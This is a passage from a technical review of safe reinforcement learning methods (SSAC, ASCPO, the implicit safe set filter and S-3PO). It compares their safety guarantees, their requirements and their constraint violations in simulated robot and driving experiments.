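With such a filter, the actions that reach the environment are exactly the safe ones. The highest achievable return therefore equals that of the best policy that never fails, whatever replacement actions the filter chooses. Oh and colleagues prove this by showing that the same equations define the optimal value in the filtered problem and the constrained one. In the pillar example, a learner that reaches the optimum would steer early, because steering earns more return than letting the filter brake.

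The result requires a perfect filter, safe starting states, bounded rewards and a learning algorithm that converges. It holds for random dynamics, which SSAC's analysis does not cover. A filter based on φ would not be perfect, since φ usually excludes some safe actions. But the same reasoning applies to the smaller set of actions that φ allows, and SSAC also confines its policy to that set. With the same index, filtering and SSAC therefore have the same best achievable return, and Theorem 1 guarantees SSAC only a local optimum.

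Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could come almost to a stop. With this filter, there were no violations while the task policy trained on either task. The other filter used a learned safety value and had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of ordinary soft actor-critic.

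These results suggest that filters need not reduce reward, but the violation-free filter needed a simulator that could run forward from the current state. The violation counts also exclude the two million steps used to train the fallback policy. SSAC needs neither a look-ahead simulator nor a separate component at run time, but it has nothing to catch a mistake by the policy network.

### A guarantee with high probability

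Changliu Liu later worked on a weaker kind of guarantee. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Liu coauthored, calls it "intractable to guarantee hard state-wise constraints in a model-free setting". The SSAC paper's guarantee depends on a feasible index, deterministic dynamics and a policy that obeys the constraint exactly, so this claim does not strictly contradict it. But the claim does suggest that such conditions are too strong to rely on in practice.

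ASCPO limits the probability that the worst cost in an episode exceeds a threshold w. It first turns the worst cost into a sum, because sums are easier to bound with existing theory. At each step, the algorithm records the amount by which the cost exceeds the previous maximum. For costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the increments are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.5.

ASCPO then requires

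mean + k·variance ≤ w

where the mean and variance are those of the worst cost across episodes, and k is a number the designer chooses. An episode stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. If ψ is 1, k = 3 gives 90% and k = 10 gives 99%. If ψ is only 0.01, k = 10 gives just 50%, because the safety margin shrinks along with the variance. A designer who wants a high probability may therefore need a very large k.

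The algorithm cannot measure the mean and variance of a new policy before running it, so it bounds them using data from the current one. The variance has two parts: variation between episodes that begin in the same state, and variation between starting states. Zhao and colleagues prove that each new policy meets the probability limit if it satisfies these bounds. The guarantee also applies during training and allows random dynamics. However, the practical version replaces some terms in the bounds with tuned parameters or averages, so the proof does not fully cover the code that produced the experimental results.

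## Simulation results during and after training

Neither the safety guarantee nor the convergence theorem fully covers the networks that Ma and coauthors trained, so the practical case for SSAC depends on experiments. They ran two, one with a simulated robot among obstacles and one with a simulated car turning left at an intersection.

### The robot among obstacles

The first experiment in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses Safety Gym's Point robot, which moves and turns on a flat surface. Ma and coauthors trained it in four obstacle set-ups with five random seeds. They compared SSAC with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, each with a cost limit of zero, and with PPO using the implicit safe set filter of Zhao and colleagues.

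The trained SSAC policy reached zero violations after a few early in training, but its final reward was lower than that of some baselines. The results are presented as training curves, so the exact reward gap is hard to determine. A curve at zero also doesn't rule out rare violations. If a policy completes 100 independent test episodes without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per episode, at 95% confidence.

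The safety index can be expected to reduce reward. With the reported parameters and a minimum distance of 0.3 metres, φ stays at or below zero only if the robot approaches an obstacle at no more than 0.87 m/s when it is one metre away and 0.12 m/s when it is half a metre away. The robot therefore has to slow down or take a wider route, whereas a policy that tolerates occasional violations can pass quickly and closely. Some of the lost reward is unavoidable if the robot is to stay safe, but some is probably lost because the index also forbids safe actions.

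The comparison with the three constrained baselines is uneven. SSAC trains on its continuous safety index, while the baselines, judging by the paper's introduction, learn from the usual 0/1 cost. SSAC's better safety record could therefore come from its richer signal, its algorithm, or both. The baselines also discard their samples after each update, while SSAC's replay buffer lets it learn from fewer steps.

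A cleaner experiment would train SSAC on the 0/1 cost, or give φ to a standard Lagrangian method with a single penalty weight. The tests in *Joint Synthesis* are a partial substitute. In those tests, plain distance, which is also a continuous signal, led to worse safety than the indices that include approach speed. This suggests that much of the safety improvement comes from the design of the index. The filtered baseline is a closer match because its filter also uses a safety index, but the filter can simulate an action before choosing it.

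### A comparison on equal terms

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed both differences for five related algorithms by rebuilding them in one framework with replay buffers and giving them all a 0/1 cost. The six tasks ranged from controlling a four-legged robot with a speed limit to driving among other cars. They tested feasible actor-critic, SSAC's predecessor, but not SSAC itself, so their results are evidence about the multiplier network but not the safety index.

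In their set-up, even a 0/1 cost can give warning of a violation, because the learner estimates all future discounted cost. It still has to experience violations before it can learn to predict them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 100 steps adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the estimate. The limit in these tests was 0.1, so the constraint would forbid the action 100 steps before the violation.

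Zhang and colleagues argue that methods of this type, including feasible actor-critic, rarely reach zero cost even after convergence, because a penalty in the training objective does not strictly enforce a constraint on each action. The same objection applies to SSAC, which also relies on a penalty. At run time, Zhang and colleagues' method corrects any action whose estimated cost is above the limit by shifting it slightly in the direction that lowers the estimate, up to 20 times. SSAC could use Q_c in the same way without a simulator, although errors in Q_c would then affect the correction as well.

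### The left turn

In the second experiment, a simulated car turns left through traffic at an intersection whose layout copies a real one. The SSAC paper says that the cost rate converges to zero but also reports a remainder of about 0.5%, which is one time step in 200 if each violating step costs 1. Ma and coauthors attribute the remainder to other simulated cars, which sometimes hit the controlled car after it had stopped.

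This explanation is plausible, since simulated drivers may not react to a stationary car as people would. But the safety rule sets a minimum distance regardless of who is at fault. The explanation also implies that the index is not always feasible in this task, because if another car is driving into a stopped one, braking no longer lowers φ, and there may be no room to move away. It also leaves open whether the controlled car should have stopped there. Settling this would require knowing, for each collision, whether an earlier action could have prevented it.

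According to the paper's abstract, there were zero violations in all environments. This matches the Safety Gym results, but it is true of the driving task only if collisions attributed to other cars don't count.

Ma and coauthors then ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, with the trained policy on a computer of the kind used in autonomous vehicles, connected to the traffic simulator. The simulator sends the traffic state to the computer, the policy network computes an action, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. This test checks that the network runs correctly on the device, that it computes each action in time for the next control step, and that the connection works.

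The test was probably not hard to pass. If the policy network has two layers of 256 units, like the multiplier network, each decision takes on the order of 100,000 multiplications, which is very little for a modern vehicle computer. The test does show a practical advantage of SSAC, which needs no search or optimisation at run time. It provides little evidence of safety on the road, because the sensors, the car's motion and the other drivers were all simulated.

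The team also tested the policy with five levels of simulated sensor noise. SSAC doesn't compute φ at run time, so noise can cause harm only by distorting the policy network's inputs. Testing with small errors in position or speed is a reasonable first check, but real sensors can also fail in ways that noise added to a known position does not reproduce, such as missing a vehicle hidden behind a truck.

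### Filtering actions during training

SSAC can violate constraints during training even if its final policy is safe. It starts with an untrained policy and an untrained Q_c, and it learns which actions raise φ by taking some of them. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could cause damage on a real robot.

The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues is designed to prevent them. It needs a simulator that can start from the robot's current state, try an action, and then return to that state. It works as follows:

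1. The policy proposes an action, and the filter simulates it for one step. If the resulting φ meets the constraint, the robot carries out the action.
2. Otherwise the filter searches in several random directions from the proposed action. It doubles the distance until it finds an allowed action or reaches the limits of the controls.
3. In each successful direction, it finds the edge of the allowed set by repeatedly halving the interval. It then picks the allowed action closest to the original proposal.
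4. If every direction fails, it searches the full range of actions on an increasingly fine grid.

The filter thus tries dangerous actions only in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report zero cost for PPO with this filter in eight Safety Gym set-ups with the Point robot, each run with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had some cost in every set-up, although their limit was zero. With a single small hazard (a circle on the floor that the robot should not enter), PPO-Lagrangian's cost per episode was 59% higher than unconstrained PPO's. These results support the SSAC paper's finding that standard constrained methods do not reach zero cost.

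The reported reward of 95% ± 9% is relative to PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a method with a learned linear safety layer. The 9% is the variation between set-ups, not the uncertainty of the average. The filtered policy earned about 107% of the three methods' mean reward in a task with one pillar, but only about 81% when the robot had to push a box past one hazard.

The filter took an average of 0.08 seconds per correction for the Point robot, using 10 search directions, and 0.46 seconds for a four-legged robot with 12 control inputs, using 20. In a separate test, simulation accounted for 98% of the computing time. The search directions are independent, so parallel computing could speed up the corrections.

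The zero-violation result also depends on a perfect simulator. In Safety Gym, the filter tests an action in the same simulator that then runs it, so its prediction is exact. On a real robot, the simulator would differ from the machine, and the filter might pass an action it should block.

### Adding an imagined cost

A policy trained behind a filter has little reason to learn safe behaviour, because the filter catches its mistakes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, address this with Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO). Changliu Liu is a coauthor of this work too. During training, the filter corrects each dangerous action, and the learner receives a cost for the action it had proposed:

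imagined cost = φ after the proposed action − φ after the corrected action

In the earlier example of a robot approaching an obstacle, coasting would raise φ from 0.18 to 0.209. If the filter applies the gentlest braking that keeps φ at 0.18, the imagined cost of coasting is about 0.03. This equals SSAC's safety index transition for coasting, as it does for any action whose correction lies on the edge of the allowed set. SSAC has to carry out the action to measure this number, while S-3PO gets it from the simulator.

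S-3PO limits the expected worst imagined cost in an episode to zero. If a policy never incurs an imagined cost and starts in a safe state, the filter never intervenes, so the policy behaves the same after the filter is removed. Sun and colleagues prove this for deterministic dynamics and a perfect simulator. They leave open what happens if the policy meets the condition only on average.

The tests of S-3PO covered nine set-ups with two random seeds. The table gives the average cost per episode in the final epoch for six of them. For pillars, the cost is the number of steps in which the robot touches one. For hazards, it is the robot's distance inside the circle, summed over all steps. "Filter only" means TRPO trained with the filter but without the imagined cost.

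| Robot and obstacles | S-3PO in training, filter on | S-3PO in testing, filter off | Filter only, in testing, filter off | Unconstrained TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.508 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.521 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0 | 0.015 | 0.691 | 3.155 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.260 | 0.384 |
| Ant (four legs), 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.356 |
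| Walker (two legs), 1 hazard | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.240 |

In most cases the imagined cost clearly helped. With eight pillars, the filter intervened in about 2% of steps in the final epoch, compared with 35% for the filter-only method, and S-3PO's policy was much safer than the filter-only policy when both ran without the filter. But S-3PO reached exactly zero violations without the filter in only four of the nine set-ups. It did worse than the filter-only method with eight hazards, and worse than unconstrained TRPO on Walker. Each test covered 10,000 steps, or ten full-length episodes, so small differences between methods mean little.

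S-3PO also lost reward in some tasks. In testing, it earned 78% of unconstrained TRPO's return with eight pillars and 84% on Ant. It earned slightly more than TRPO on Walker, but that was the task in which it failed to become safe.

In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Sun and colleagues promise "zero training violations". The final-epoch figures support this for most set-ups but contradict it for Walker. The cost rate over all of training was also slightly above zero, at 0.0002 per step, on Ant and with eight pillars. With eight pillars, that would be about 1,200 steps of contact in six million training steps.

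The filter-only method let through more violations, with some cost in the final training epoch in seven of the nine set-ups. For the Point robot, this cost rose from 0.002 with one pillar to 0.043 with four and 0.071 with eight. The design rule assumes a single critical obstacle, which is less likely to hold in crowded environments. The rule also assumes free control over acceleration and turning, which is doubtful for a walking robot and may explain the result on Walker. So the zero violations that Zhao and colleagues found in their eight set-ups do not hold for every robot and layout.

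### What each method needs

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues included SSAC in their experiments, so the reported results do not rank the three methods directly. Their requirements are easier to compare:

| | SSAC | Implicit safe set filter | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety index designed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resettable simulator during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resettable simulator after training | No | Yes | No |
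| Reported violations during training | A few, early on | None in its own tests | None in the final epoch of most tasks |
| Protection if the trained policy errs | None | Filter | None |

Apart from the safety index, SSAC has the fewest requirements because it never has to return to an earlier state. This matters most when a robot has to learn in the real world for lack of an accurate simulator, but its early violations would then be real too. With a good simulator, a designer can let SSAC make its mistakes harmlessly in simulation and then transfer the finished policy. A filter becomes more useful if the real robot has to keep learning after the transfer, provided the simulator runs fast enough and predicts the robot's motion accurately.
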